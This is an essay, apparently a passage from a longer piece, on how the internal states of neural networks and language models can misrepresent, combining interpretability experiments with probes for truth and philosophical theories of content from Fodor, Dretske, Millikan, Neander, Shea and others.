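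Laubrock also pushed the activations along the direction that separates true from false, but this had no reliable effect on either base model's answers. Laubrock describes the OLMo 2 base model as using the information only weakly, and could not establish whether the Apertus base model used it with the wrong sign. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the same push moved the answers towards the correct one. By then OLMo 2 ranked about 99% of the pairs correctly, and Apertus almost all of them.

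Baker and colleagues would count misuse as another kind of misrepresentation. In their example, a person wearing prism glasses reaches to one side of an object even though their visual system preserves the information about where it is. This is partly a disagreement about words, but the distinction between a false vector and a misused one matters because it determines whether to correct the vector or fix the layers that receive it.

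Laubrock's other probe learned from plain statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India". On the negated statements, it ranked the pairs correctly only 18% of the time in the OLMo 2 base model and 16% in Apertus. Laubrock argues that the probe had found a direction for whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the word "not". Bokaro and China do not belong together, so the vector is right about that, and it looks wrong only if the direction is labeled "truth". Laubrock did not test whether the models' answers followed this direction from one statement to the next.

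The two properties always coincide in plain statements but differ in negated ones. Harding recommends looking for inputs like these, where the properties differ. If no intervention can change one property without changing the other, she allows that it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent.

After supervised fine-tuning, a probe trained on plain statements ranked about 69% of the negated pairs correctly in OLMo 2, while the model's own answers were 99% correct. Most of the probe's errors were therefore on pairs that the model answered correctly, so treating these errors as false representations would mean explaining mistakes the model did not make.

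Harding's definition covers harmless misrepresentations, but her test misses them. Suppose BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb in "John danced waltzes across room the" and still correctly classifies the sentence as ungrammatical. The vector leads the upper layers to process a noun as a verb, which fits her definition, and she says that such processing usually, but not always, makes performance worse. But her formal test counts a vector as misrepresenting only if correcting it improves the output, and here the output is already correct. The simplest solution is to keep her definition and use the test only to find misrepresentations that cause errors. This fits her advice to apply the test to inputs on which the system fails.

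If correcting a false state doesn't change the network's behaviour, that doesn't prove the state was harmless. Yetman points out that behaviour can be overdetermined. If two positions in the network both carry the false label, correcting one may leave the wrong answer in place even though both contributed to it.

A useful policy can also produce false states. Baker and colleagues give the example of an animal that represents a predator as nearby far too often. Running from nothing is much less harmful than failing to run from a predator, so the animal may be better off with frequent false alarms.

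### Upstream faults and shifted inputs

Harding gives two examples of how an incorrect representation can arise. In one, a fault occurs in the upstream system as it produces the vector. With "waltzes", an attention step might bring in too little information from "danced", so that the lower layers produce a vector typical of the word's use as a verb. The model would still have applied its weights correctly. Calling this a fault therefore presupposes some standard for what the upstream system is supposed to do.

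Whether a fault is upstream also depends on where the researcher cuts the network. In one of his experiments on OLMo 2, Laubrock replaced the base version's vectors at the positions of the negated statement with the fine-tuned version's, after layer 12 of 32. This closed 82% of the gap between the two versions' scores even though the later layers were still the base model's own, so most of the problem was upstream of that cut. At the last position of the prompt, deeper in the network, the probe was already almost perfect, so the problem was downstream of a cut there. In Apertus, swapping the statement's vectors closed at most 23% of the gap at any layer tested.

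Harding's other example is a shift in the inputs, where the upstream system works as before but the new inputs differ from those on which its vectors matched the property. Laubrock produced such a failure by fine-tuning OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of whether a German news text was written by a human or an AI. The model then separated AI from human texts almost perfectly when ranking unseen news. On short chat messages, it ranked a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human one only about 34% of the time, compared with 44% after the same training with random labels. The features that mark AI-written news do not mark AI-written chat messages in the same way, and the model's answers on the chats followed the predictions of a probe trained on news.

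Whether a shift produces misrepresentation depends partly on which inputs belong to the task. Suppose the invented task gains another 1,000 words, again half nouns and half verbs, and the system reads only 5% of the new ones correctly. Relative to the original task, the other 950 are new false readings. But over all 2,000 words, the reading is right half the time and by itself carries no information, so relative to the larger task the same errors look like the absence of a representation. A researcher therefore has to fix the set of inputs before deciding between misrepresentation and absence.

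Philosophers also disagree about these cases. Harding notes that some theories of content based on biological function, such as Karen Neander's, usually deny that a state misrepresents when the environment is what has changed.

A shift can even happen within one conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. The probe's predictions flipped, so it classified false answers as factual. The model's accuracy on general science questions fell from 99% to 12%, as instructed.

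They suggest that the probe may have been tracking the answer the model treats as called for, which is normally the true one. If so, the vectors were right about what they represented, as with Bokaro and China. When Lampinen and colleagues included opposite-day prompts in the probe's training data, they found a direction that tracked factuality in both settings, so the activations still contained that information.

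Even this more robust probe flipped in some long conversations. After a scripted exchange in which the model appeared to claim spiritual powers, the probe classified false answers about chakras as factual, and the model's own accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to 0%. The probe's readings on general science questions stayed roughly the same. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the side the model was playing, which is consistent with the activations representing what the current role requires. In the chakra conversation, the activations may instead have misrepresented the facts, since the model's answers were also wrong. Lampinen and colleagues recorded the activations only after a "yes" or "no" was already in the text, and they acknowledge that they therefore had no straightforward way to check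 whether these activations cause the model's answers.

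## Why correlation alone cannot make a state wrong

In the invented task with 1,000 words, one reading occurred for 475 verbs and 25 nouns. Counting the nouns as errors assumes that the reading means "verb", which the correlation alone does not establish. The reading carries 0.71 bits about whether a word is a verb, but 1 bit about whether it is one of those 500 words. If a state means whatever it correlates with most closely, this one means "one of these 500 words" and is never wrong.

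The 500 words form an artificial category, but mutual information does not favour natural categories over artificial ones. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise the same difficulty for studies that compare the activations of different models. They argue that correlations cannot explain why a state has one content and not another, or separate a correct representation from an error. This is an old difficulty in the philosophy of mind, which Jerry Fodor named the disjunction problem.

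### The disjunction problem

The dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* introduces the problem to people who study neural networks with an example usually credited to Fodor. Someone looks out of a window at night, sees a cow, and takes it for a horse. The argument that this person has made no mistake runs as follows:

1. A state represents whatever it reliably correlates with.
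2. The person's "horse" state occurs when there is a horse and also when there is a cow at night, so it reliably correlates with things that are either horses or cows at night.
3. The state therefore represents "horse or cow at night".
4. The animal outside is a cow at night, so the state is right about it.

The same argument would rule out any other supposed error, because anything that triggers the state would count as something it represents. Since people do make mistakes, most philosophers conclude that the first premise is false.

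Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, put the argument in terms of causes. Only something that is the case can cause anything, so if the cause of a belief is also the condition that would make it true, the belief is true. Fodor considered accepting that false belief is in a certain sense impossible, but by 1987 he had proposed his own solution.

Counting only reliable links does not rule out the link from cows to the "horse" state, as Robert Cummins argues in *Covariance II*, a chapter of his 1989 book on mental representation. Any link becomes reliable if the circumstances are described in enough detail, such as this cow in this light at this distance. Some mistakes are also completely regular, as when a person takes every shrew for a mouse. In Cummins's words, misrepresentation is "always upstaged by a redescription of the alleged content".

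A more promising reply is that what a state represents depends only on what causes it under normal conditions. In good light, only horses cause the "horse" state, so it means "horse". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives two objections. First, the theory must explain why the state still means "horse" in the dark, rather than meaning "horse" by day and "horse or cow" by night. Second, even in good light, a horse affects the brain only through a pattern on the retina. The state correlates with that pattern at least as well as with the horse, so the theory needs a reason to say that the state represents the horse. Philosophers call this the distality problem.

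### States that are wrong every time

An inverted code, a state that gives the opposite label every time, is a harder case for correlation theories than the occasional errors in the horse example. Suppose a task has equally many nouns and verbs, and a state takes the value "verb" for every noun and "noun" for every verb. The state carries 1 bit of information about the label, as a perfect code would, because swapping the names of a state's values never changes its mutual information with anything. Under a correlation theory, the inverted code is therefore a perfect code in which the value we labelled "noun" means "verb".

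If a value in a network is high for every word that isn't a noun and low for every noun, correlation alone suggests that it correctly represents non-nouns. Sometimes that is right, since a number in a network has no built-in connection with nouns. But it is wrong if the rest of the network uses a high value as a sign of a noun, because the network will then process every noun as a non-noun and vice versa. A probe trained on the true labels would not reveal the problem, because it would learn the inversion and predict every label correctly.

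The prism glasses mentioned earlier, which flip the image that enters the eyes, are an example. Baker and colleagues find it intuitive to say that a new wearer, who reaches to the wrong side, misrepresents where things are. Yet a measure of information would be the same for this person as for someone without the glasses.

Suppose the wearer gets used to the glasses entirely by changing how the brain turns visual states into arm movements. The visual states still correlate with the positions of objects exactly as they did on the first day, but they now lead to successful reaches. If the states were wrong on the first day and are now right, the difference must lie in how the brain uses them.

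Baker and colleagues use the example to distinguish three levels at which scientists talk about representation. At Level 1, any state that carries information about something represents it. At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals, or in a format that the system could use. At Level 3, the state must affect what happens downstream. They don't rank the levels, because each suits different research questions, but they find no principle for identifying misrepresentation at Level 1.

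At Level 2, a goal can supply the missing standard. People often see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose a brain area responds identically to faces and to outlets that look like faces. At Level 1, it represents "face or outlet" and is always right. At Level 2, if its task is to find other people, its response to an outlet is a mistake. This solves the disjunction problem only if something determines the task, and Level 2 leaves that choice to the researcher.

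Regular error is also a problem for some of the more elaborate theories below. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, considers the possibility that nothing is really coloured. Colour experiences would then misrepresent objects in the same way every time, and real colours could not have fixed what the experiences represent, because there would never have been any. She argues that the theories of Fred Dretske, Fodor and Ruth Millikan have difficulty allowing for this possibility, which she considers a serious objection to them.

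### Dretske: learning periods and indicator functions

Dretske's first solution, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), was to divide a learner's life into two periods. During training, a teacher makes sure the learner meets horses in good conditions, and the learner develops a state that responds to them. After training, the state means "horse", so it is false when a cow at night triggers it.

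Fodor objected that no principled line separates learning from the use of what one has learned. Children use a word correctly, then incorrectly, then correctly again, and may never stop adjusting how they use it. He also objected that if the learner had seen a cow at night just before training ended, the cow would have triggered the state too, so the learner might just as well have learned "horse or cow at night". Appealing to the teacher's intention to teach "horse" would explain the meaning of the learner's state by the meaning of the teacher's thoughts, which the theory leaves unexplained.

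Dretske later used functions to explain how a state can be wrong. On his account, a state indicates a condition only if the condition holds and, given suitable background circumstances, the state guarantees it. Indication therefore leaves no room for error. A state *represents* a condition if its function is to indicate that condition. Things can fail to perform their functions, as a damaged heart fails to pump blood, so a state can represent a condition that doesn't hold.

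Dretske applied this idea to ocean bacteria that cannot live in oxygen-rich water. Their tiny internal magnets, called magnetosomes, respond to the Earth's magnetic field and steer them down towards sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die. If the magnetosomes' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, they seem to misrepresent it in this case. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have done so correctly and the bacteria were just unlucky. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske found both descriptions plausible, so he couldn't treat the case as a clear error.

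Adding a second detector does not help, because if the bacteria could also find the sediment by sensing darkness, their internal state might have the function of indicating "magnetic north or reduced light". In 1986, Dretske proposed that only creatures that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing have states with definite contents, because no fixed list of cues then covers every way of detecting it. This would rule out misrepresentation by innate senses, and he later seems to have dropped the requirement. In *Indication and adaptation* (1992), Godfrey-Smith argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, although he thinks the failure points towards a better theory.

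### Fodor: asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution does not rely on functions or history. Horses cause the "horse" state, and so do cows seen at night, but he argues that the second connection depends on the first. Cows cause the state only because they look like horses, so they would not cause it if horses didn't. The horse connection does not depend on the cow connection in the same way, because a person could learn to tell the animals apart and still respond to horses. Fodor concludes that the state means "horse". The dependence has to hold at the time in question, however the person came to have the state.

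Cummins challenges the claim of asymmetry by asking how one would break each connection. He uses mice and shrews, which both cause a "mouse" state by looking mousey. Fodor needs the first of these statements to be true and the second to be false:

- If mice did not cause the state, shrews would not cause it.
- If shrews did not cause the state, mice would not cause it.

One way to break a connection is to stop mousey looks from causing the state. Then neither animal causes it, and both statements are true. The other way is to change how one of the animals looks. The other animal still causes the state, so both statements are false. Fodor gets the result he needs only by using the first method for the first statement and the second method for the second. Cummins admits he has no decisive argument against mixing the methods this way, but he doubts that doing so could explain why the state means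 "mouse".

It is also unclear what would produce the dependence. An electrode could probably trigger the "horse" state directly, and this connection would not depend on horses. Saying that cows are different because people mistake them for horses assumes that the state already means "horse", which the theory was supposed to explain.

### Millikan and Neander: functions fixed by selection

On biological accounts of function, a heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped earlier hearts survive and spread. Its thumping sound has no such history, so making the sound is not its function. Millikan and Karen Neander both use such functions to explain error, but Millikan starts with the systems that use a representation, while Neander starts with the systems that produce it.

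Millikan starts with the consumer, the part of a system that responds to a state, and asks what generally had to be true when its response helped in the past. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger nearby, so the splash means that there is danger nearby now, and it is false if there is none.

This replaces the first premise of the disjunction argument. The splash can mean danger even if it correlates better with something else, and even if most splashes are false alarms, provided that enough are true for the response to be worth keeping. A falling branch that causes a splash does not become part of what the signal means, because diving away from branches is not what made the response useful.

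The main objection to this method is that it makes contents too specific. A frog's tongue-snapping response helped its ancestors only when the food was free of dangerous infection and no crow stood nearby. On a strict reading, the frog's visual state would then represent "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the visual system receives no signals about infections or crows, so it cannot have the function of producing states that match such conditions. Critics have questioned whether this reply fits her original theory.

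Paul Pietroski raises a related objection with his story of the kimu. The kimu are colour-blind animals until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy the state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it helps them escape the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state means something like "no snorf this way". Pietroski thinks it obviously means "red", since the kimu would walk up to a red flag surrounded by snorf. Millikan accepts the consequence and distinguishes the property that a state represents from the property that causes it.

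Neander starts with the producer, the system that generates the state. On her account, a visual state represents red if natural selection favoured the visual system for producing that state in response to red. Selection can only favour sensitivities a system has, and the kimu's eyes respond to red, not to the absence of snorf, so the state represents red. She handles the distality problem by noting that a visual system responds to patterns of light as a means of responding to objects, and not the reverse.

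Both theories make correctness depend on the distant past. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, object that this history lies outside the system and plays no causal role within it. Only an outside observer who knew the history could tell what the state was supposed to indicate, and that observer's own representations would need explaining too. A defender of selection could reply that history explains why the mechanism exists and has its present form, even though it is not one of the mechanism's working parts.

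### Shea and Cummins: tasks and targets

Nicholas Shea keeps the idea of function but allows it more sources. In his account, a system has a task function when it produces an outcome robustly (in response to different inputs and across a range of conditions) and some process has stabilised that outcome. The process can be natural selection, individual learning or a contribution to the system's own survival. Deliberate design can also supply the function, so the theory can apply to artificial systems. An internal state represents a condition when the relation between them helps explain how the system achieves the outcome. If a rat has learned to find food in a maze, for example, a state that correlates with the food's location could explain the rat's success. The same state can explain a failure if it occurs when the food is elsewhere.

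Critics object that Shea's conditions for having representations are too easy to meet. A plant that closes its flowers in response to both temperature and light meets the robustness condition, at least minimally, although one that responds to temperature alone does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises the question of whether Shea inherits the problem of overly specific contents, because his method of fixing content resembles Millikan's.

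Cummins's later book, *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), gives a different account, which separates a representation's content from its target. The target is what the representation is supposed to represent on a particular occasion, as determined by the function of the mechanism using it. The content is what the representation does represent, which for Cummins depends on its structure, much as the layout of a map fits some towns and not others. An error occurs when the content doesn't match the target. If a chess program's record of the current board has a bishop on the wrong square, the record accurately describes a different position, but it is an error because its target is the current one.

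On this view, a representation could be wrong every time, because its content does not depend on how often it matches its target. The main objection is that structure only weakly constrains content. The same structure fits a great many things if the corresponding parts are chosen suitably, and a state with only two possible values fits almost anything that comes in two kinds. Targets also depend on functions, so the view faces disputes like the one about the bacteria.

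### Usher: statistical accounts

Marius Usher (2001) tried to solve the problem with statistics alone. He proposed that a state represents the class of objects with which it has the greatest mutual information, measured separately for each class. For a state R and a class C, the measure compares the probability of the state when a member of C is present with its probability overall:

log₂ [p(R|C) / p(R)]

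The overall probability p(R) is the same for every class, so on this theory the state represents the class whose members are most likely to produce it, which need not be the class that produces it most often. Robert Rupert (1999) proposed a similar theory of thoughts about natural kinds, such as animal species. In an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one kind of object triggers a state on four of six encounters, a second on three of three, and a third on one of four. The state represents the second kind, although the first triggered it four times and the second only three.

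This rules out the disjunction "horse or cow at night" in the simple case. Suppose that horses trigger the "horse" state 95% of the time and cows at night trigger it 30% of the time. If the two are equally common, the combined class triggers it 62.5% of the time, which is less than 95%, so the state represents "horse". The probability for any combined class is a weighted average of the probabilities for its parts, so it can never exceed the highest of them.

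But the same arithmetic favours classes that are too narrow. If horses in good light trigger the state 99% of the time, then "horse in good light" scores higher than "horse". Rupert avoids this by admitting only natural kinds as candidates, which requires an independent account of natural kinds. A pattern on the retina would also score higher than "horse", because every horse that triggers the state does so through some such pattern. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober examine 8 basic theories that rely only on probabilities and causes, along with 240 hybrids of them. They argue that such a theory must solve the disjunction and distality problems together, which they call "the hard problem".

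A purely statistical account can allow for exceptions to a correlation, but it also cannot count a fully inverted code as wrong. If every verb triggers the "noun" value and no noun does, verbs are the class most likely to produce that value. On that account, the value therefore represents verbs and is always right.

### Limited decoders and failed predictions

Baker and colleagues suggested in 2026 that the limits of a decoder could supply a standard for when a state is wrong. In their example, neural responses to faces and to objects that look like faces occupy separate regions of activity space, but no straight boundary divides them. A sufficiently flexible decoder could classify every case correctly, but even the best linear decoder would get some wrong. If the system can use only linear decoders, these mistakes may count as misrepresentations.

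This shows how a state can carry full information about a property and still be wrong about it in particular cases. But the errors, like usable information, depend on the choice of decoder. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that work at Level 2 depends on the researcher's assumptions about which formats the system can use and which tasks are relevant to it, and that such work cannot settle disagreements about these assumptions. The proposal is much stronger if experiments show that the downstream system has the limit in question and acts on the resulting mistakes, but it then relies on how the system actually uses the state, as at Level 3.

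Another proposal uses the system's own expectations as the standard for error. In a comment on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp*, a reader suggests that the response to the cow is a mistake only if it leads to bad predictions. If someone confidently expects to see a horse when they switch on a torch but sees a cow, they were wrong. If they thought a horse and a cow equally likely, their state may have meant "horse or cow at night".

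Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya defend a more developed version, in which a system's state is supposed to indicate snakes only if the system itself could in principle detect that it had mistaken something else for a snake. For example, a person who takes a rope for a snake assumes that the object has hidden properties, such as being able to move and bite, and can discover that it does not. This explains how a perception can be wrong without appealing to evolution.

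A prediction must have content before it can fail, so the proposal must explain where that content comes from. If the state that stands for "it will bite" gets its content from correlation, the disjunction problem applies to that state too, and if it gets its content from further predictions, the same question arises about them. The proposal also excludes simple systems that never check their responses. A frog that snaps at a pellet and learns nothing from the taste might never have misrepresented anything.

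### Two tests: the frog and Swampman

Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things. In the wild these are usually flies or other food, but a flying air-gun pellet triggers the same internal state. Bergman observes that the state does not seem to represent pellets, even if they reliably cause it. What it does represent is much less obvious.

For Millikan it represents frog food, because snapping helped the frog's ancestors when it got them food. For Neander it represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's eyes are sensitive to those features and not to nutritional value. Nicholas Agar combines the two descriptions, and Manolo Martínez argues that the content is closer to "fly", the natural kind that explains why the visible features and the food so often occur together. Bergman regards the content as indeterminate, but thinks this is acceptable because the indeterminacy resembles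 ordinary vagueness. The theories therefore give different verdicts on the same snap at a pellet:

| Theory | What the frog's state represents | Verdict on the pellet |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food | False |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | True |
| Agar | Small, dark, moving frog food | False |
| Martínez | A fly | False |
| Bergman | Indeterminate | No settled verdict |

The philosophers can agree about the pellet, the state, the snap and the evolutionary history and still disagree about which of these facts sets the standard for correctness, so further measurements of the frog would not settle the dispute. Neander defends her verdict by arguing that contents such as "small, dark and moving" are what scientists need to explain how a frog's vision works. Other theorists want the content to explain why the behaviour benefits the frog, and "food" does that better.

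Donald Davidson introduced Swampman in 1987. Particles in a swamp come together by accident to form an exact physical duplicate of Davidson, who walks, talks and reaches for cups just as Davidson would. Swampman has no evolutionary past and has learned nothing. If functions come from history, his brain states have no functions and therefore no contents. On that view, he makes no error when he reaches for a cup that isn't there, although Davidson would be making one in the same physical state.

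Fodor's theory gives the opposite answer, because Swampman's present dispositions are the same as Davidson's. Theories that define a function by what would now help the organism survive also give the opposite answer. Shea's account falls in between. As Landau and Keren describe it, Swampman starts without settled contents but acquires them as he interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure.

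Millikan and Neander, who defend historical theories, hold that the intuition about Swampman is mistaken. They compare it to the belief, natural in 1700, that there could be water without H₂O. This was never possible, and they think thoughts without a history are impossible too. David Papineau, another defender, replies that his theory concerns what mental states are in the actual world, so an imaginary exception does not refute it. The case still shows that a historical theory commits its defenders to the claim that two systems can be physically identical while only one of them is capable of error.

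The frog example also illustrates why theorists disagree about unfavourable environments. A healthy frog in a laboratory full of pellets will starve if it keeps snapping at them. Its visual states are false on Millikan's theory but true on Neander's. On Neander's account, the problem is that small, dark, moving things are no longer food. Neander does allow that a frog can misrepresent, for example when brain damage makes it snap at an experimenter's hand, which is neither small nor dark.

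On Neander's theory, a person's surroundings can cause misrepresentation by triggering a state when the feature it represents is absent. For example, unusual lighting can make a person's "red" state occur when nothing red is there, and the state is then false. If the feature is present but no longer brings its usual benefit, the state is not a misrepresentation.

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya apply similar reasoning to a network that classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old. If the network has learned to detect wrinkles, it has detected them correctly, and the classification is a mistake only to an observer who wanted the network to detect age.

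## What sets the standard of correctness in a language model

Philosophers developed most theories of content for animals, whose functions come from evolution and learning. For a language model, the standard of correctness could come from training, in which developers first train the model to predict text and then usually train it to give answers that people prefer. It could also come from a task that a user sets in a prompt, or from one that researchers use to study the model, even if nobody trained it for that task.

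Even with experiments, we need a standard of correctness. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) points out that probes and interventions can show that a state carries information and affects the output, but not that it can be wrong. Showing that also requires a theory of what the state has the function of representing.

### A flat-earth pamphlet

In the dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a speaker called Steve compares a language model's statement that the Earth is flat to a false sentence in Wikipedia, which is an error only relative to the people who read it. He says that "by its own lights" the model is doing a good job of predicting the next token.

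To compare the possible standards, suppose a model reads a pamphlet containing the words "The Earth is flat, so a ship that sails far enough will reach the" and correctly predicts "edge". Suppose also that an internal state marks the claim that the Earth is flat as true. In other words, some pattern of activations separates true claims from false ones across many ordinary texts, the later layers rely on it, and the vector for this claim is of the kind that usually goes with true ones. The output is right, but the standards disagree about the state:

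| Source of the standard | Verdict on the state |
|---|---|
| A task the researcher stipulates | Wrong if the chosen property is truth, right if it is what the author asserts |
| The next-token objective | Wrong only if the state's job is to track the facts |
| Fine-tuning for accurate answers | Wrong if this training selected the state for its part in true answers |
| A task set in the prompt | Right if the user wants the pamphlet continued, wrong if the user wants it checked |
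| Predictions drawn from the state | Wrong only if it leads to bad predictions elsewhere |

### Stipulated tasks

In Harding's account, the researcher stipulates the task and the labels. If the property is whether a claim is true, the correct label here is "false" but the later layers read the state as "true", so it meets her definition of misrepresentation. The error is harmless, since correcting it would probably make the model less likely to predict "edge". If the property is whether the author presents the claim as true, the same state is correct. The two properties have the same value in most texts, so the model's ordinary behaviour may not favour either choice.

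The first verdict is also hard to reconcile with her claim that a representation is incorrect because it leads to incorrect processing. If the task is to predict the next word, the processing that produced "edge" did what the task required.

Harding stipulates the task for practical reasons. On Shea's theory, learning can give a system a task. This is not straightforward to apply to a neural network, even though its developers write down the objective, because pre-training and fine-tuning use different objectives and researchers often want to explain how a model performs a task for which nobody optimised it. Harding also wants to avoid the dispute over whether a system trained on text can represent the world at all. Settling it in the models' favour would not tell us which features they represent, and even if it were settled against them, researchers would still have useful explanations that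 mention representations and would need some way to assess them.

### Training objectives

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, prefers to look for the standard in the model's training. Following Shea, he counts an outcome as successful if outcomes of that kind helped stabilise the behaviour that produces them. In pre-training, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the learning algorithm adjusts the weights according to which token actually came next. This procedure does not detect when the likeliest continuation of a text is false.

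Williams illustrates the consequence with a model that answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people hear about it at first and most keep writing "Warsaw". The model's answer is now false, but it is still the most probable continuation, so a model trained only to predict text has succeeded.

By this standard "edge" is also a success, but the state that led to it may still be wrong. Williams notes that a model might work out the facts in order to find a probable continuation. To continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the real capitals and then make its answer less accurate. A state can therefore have the function of tracking facts even if the system's overall task is only to produce probable text. The flat-earth state is wrong about the pamphlet if it has this function, because tracking facts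 helps with most of the training text, but right if its function is to track what the author would assert.

Williams suggests an experiment to distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would alter the activations to match either the facts or the statistics of word use more closely, and see which change improves the model's performance more. The facts and the statistics can differ where a country's name occurs more often with another city than with its capital, as may be true of Australia and Sydney. The measure of performance has to suit the model's training. Chen and colleagues (2023) altered two models' activations to match a city's real coordinates less closely, and the models became worse at naming the city's country. Williams objects that they scored the answers for truth, although these models had been trained only to predict text and so should be scored on how probable their answers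 were. Chen and colleagues also did not test the rival explanation based on word statistics.

Fine-tuning can add a different standard of correctness. In a common method, people compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its ratings serve as the reward for further training. If the raters look for honesty, training can discourage an answer because it is false. Williams concludes that a model trained this way can acquire the task of giving true answers. Millière and Buckner report a similar argument by Mollo and Millière that this kind of training can give internal states the function of representing the world.

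On this view, the flat-earth state is wrong if fine-tuning selected it because it contributed to true answers. A model without such training might have identical activations when it processes the pamphlet and yet make no internal error, just as Swampman might make no error in the same physical state as Davidson.

One difficulty is that raters reward what they believe to be true, so raters who had not heard about Kraków would keep preferring "Warsaw". A defender could reply that the training still favours truth as long as the raters are usually right, just as a beaver's splash can mean danger despite many false alarms.

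A more serious difficulty is that training rewards the model's outputs, while misrepresentation concerns a state inside it. One reader of *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp* comments that a network could recognise objects perfectly even if each component responded to a strange mixture, such as horses, cows at night and submarines, provided it had enough components in the right arrangement. Another suggests that later parts of a network might correct the mistakes of an imperfect cat detector. In either case, rewarding correct outputs would not show that any one component was meant to respond only to horses or only to cats.

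On a third view, a state's function depends on the selection it will face in the future. Suppose someone mistakes a cow for a horse at night, a friend points out the horns, and from then on cows at night no longer trigger the "horse" state. The earlier response was then a malfunction because it was going to be corrected. For a language model, this would mean that today's errors depend on whether its developers decide to train it again, and a model whose weights never change again could not make errors.

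### Prompts and predictions

A user could ask a model to continue the pamphlet or to check its facts. If the prompt sets the standard, a state that marks the claim as true suits the first request but is wrong for the second. This fits the "opposite day" experiment described earlier, in which a prompt reversed both the model's answers and a probe's readings.

Harding leaves open whether a system can acquire a task in Shea's sense by learning it from a prompt. Such learning changes none of the model's weights, and the prompt has no history of stabilising the model's behaviour. Perhaps fine-tuning stabilises a general tendency to follow instructions and each prompt supplies the details, but then the standard ultimately comes from fine-tuning. The pamphlet alone contains no instruction, so it gives the model no task beyond what the model normally does with text.

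The proposal that a state is wrong only if it causes bad predictions does not depend on the model's training history. The commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp* who proposed it rejects the appeal to functions, because people can mistake a comet for a star even if the difference never mattered to their ancestors' survival. The model correctly predicted "edge", so on this proposal the state does not yet count as wrong. But suppose the pamphlet then quotes an astronomer's reply. If the state leads the model to predict that the astronomer will agree that the Earth is flat, the prediction fails and the state was wrong. If the model predicts that the astronomer will disagree, the state may only have represented that the pamphlet's author believes the claim.

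This proposal gives researchers something to test, but a model that handles only text makes predictions only about text. If every writer believed that the Earth was flat, a state that represented it as flat would never cause a bad prediction, so under the proposal the state could not qualify as an error about the Earth.

Whether the model is wrong in these cases also depends on what kind of state the representation is. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, warn that a probe for truth may instead have found something like "widely believed by experts". They also distinguish belief from acceptance, which is treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer who accepts a client's story for the purposes of a trial makes no mistake even if the story is false. The model might likewise accept that the Earth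 is flat in order to continue the pamphlet. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly constant across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with the practical stakes. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse to distinguish the two, because doing so requires observations in many contexts.

### An algorithm with the error built in

Geiger and colleagues show that looking at what the network computes does not avoid these disputes. On this approach, if the network runs an algorithm with a step that checks whether two things are the same, a wrong result at that step would be an error. They develop the approach with a theory of causal abstraction, which specifies when a network counts as running an algorithm.

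Their example is the same-or-different task described earlier. The algorithm, M, is that of the toy circuit, which answers "yes" when B₁ (whether the shapes match) equals B₂ (whether the faces match). To test whether M describes a network, a researcher:

1. matches each variable in M to a part of the network, with a rule for reading the variable's value from the activations there;
2. changes the part matched to B₂, for example by copying in activations from an input with different faces;
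3. makes the corresponding change to B₂ in M and runs both;
4. checks that the network ends up in a state that corresponds to M's.

M is a causal abstraction of the network N if the two agree for every intervention i in the chosen set:

τ(result of running N under i) = result of running M under ω(i)

Here τ reads the values of M's variables from the network's activations, and ω translates an intervention on the network into one on M.

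In a network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, one unit subtracts the number for the right face from the number for the left, another does the reverse, and both replace negative results with 0. Both units are 0 if the faces match, and exactly one is positive if they differ, so the rule is that B₂ is 1 when the two units are equal.

Trained networks are harder to interpret. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that the weights of a network trained on this task give no insight into whether it implements the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues report that no grouping of the trained network's units matched M's variables directly, but that M fit after they rotated a hidden layer's activation space. They call this kind of change of coordinates a translation.

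Suppose a network follows M except that it treats a grin and a grimace as the same expression. With ten possible expressions, there are 100 ordered pairs of faces, and M correctly describes how the network handles 98 of them. For the other two, the network enters the state it normally enters when the faces match, and answers incorrectly. It is natural to say that the network has misrepresented the faces as having the same expression.

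But another algorithm, M\*, is the same as M except that its version of B₂ is also 1 for a grin paired with a grimace. M\* correctly describes the network's behavior on all 100 pairs, so strictly the network implements M\* and not M. On this description, the internal state means "the same expression, or a grin with a grimace", and no internal state misrepresents anything, even though the final answers are still wrong for the task.

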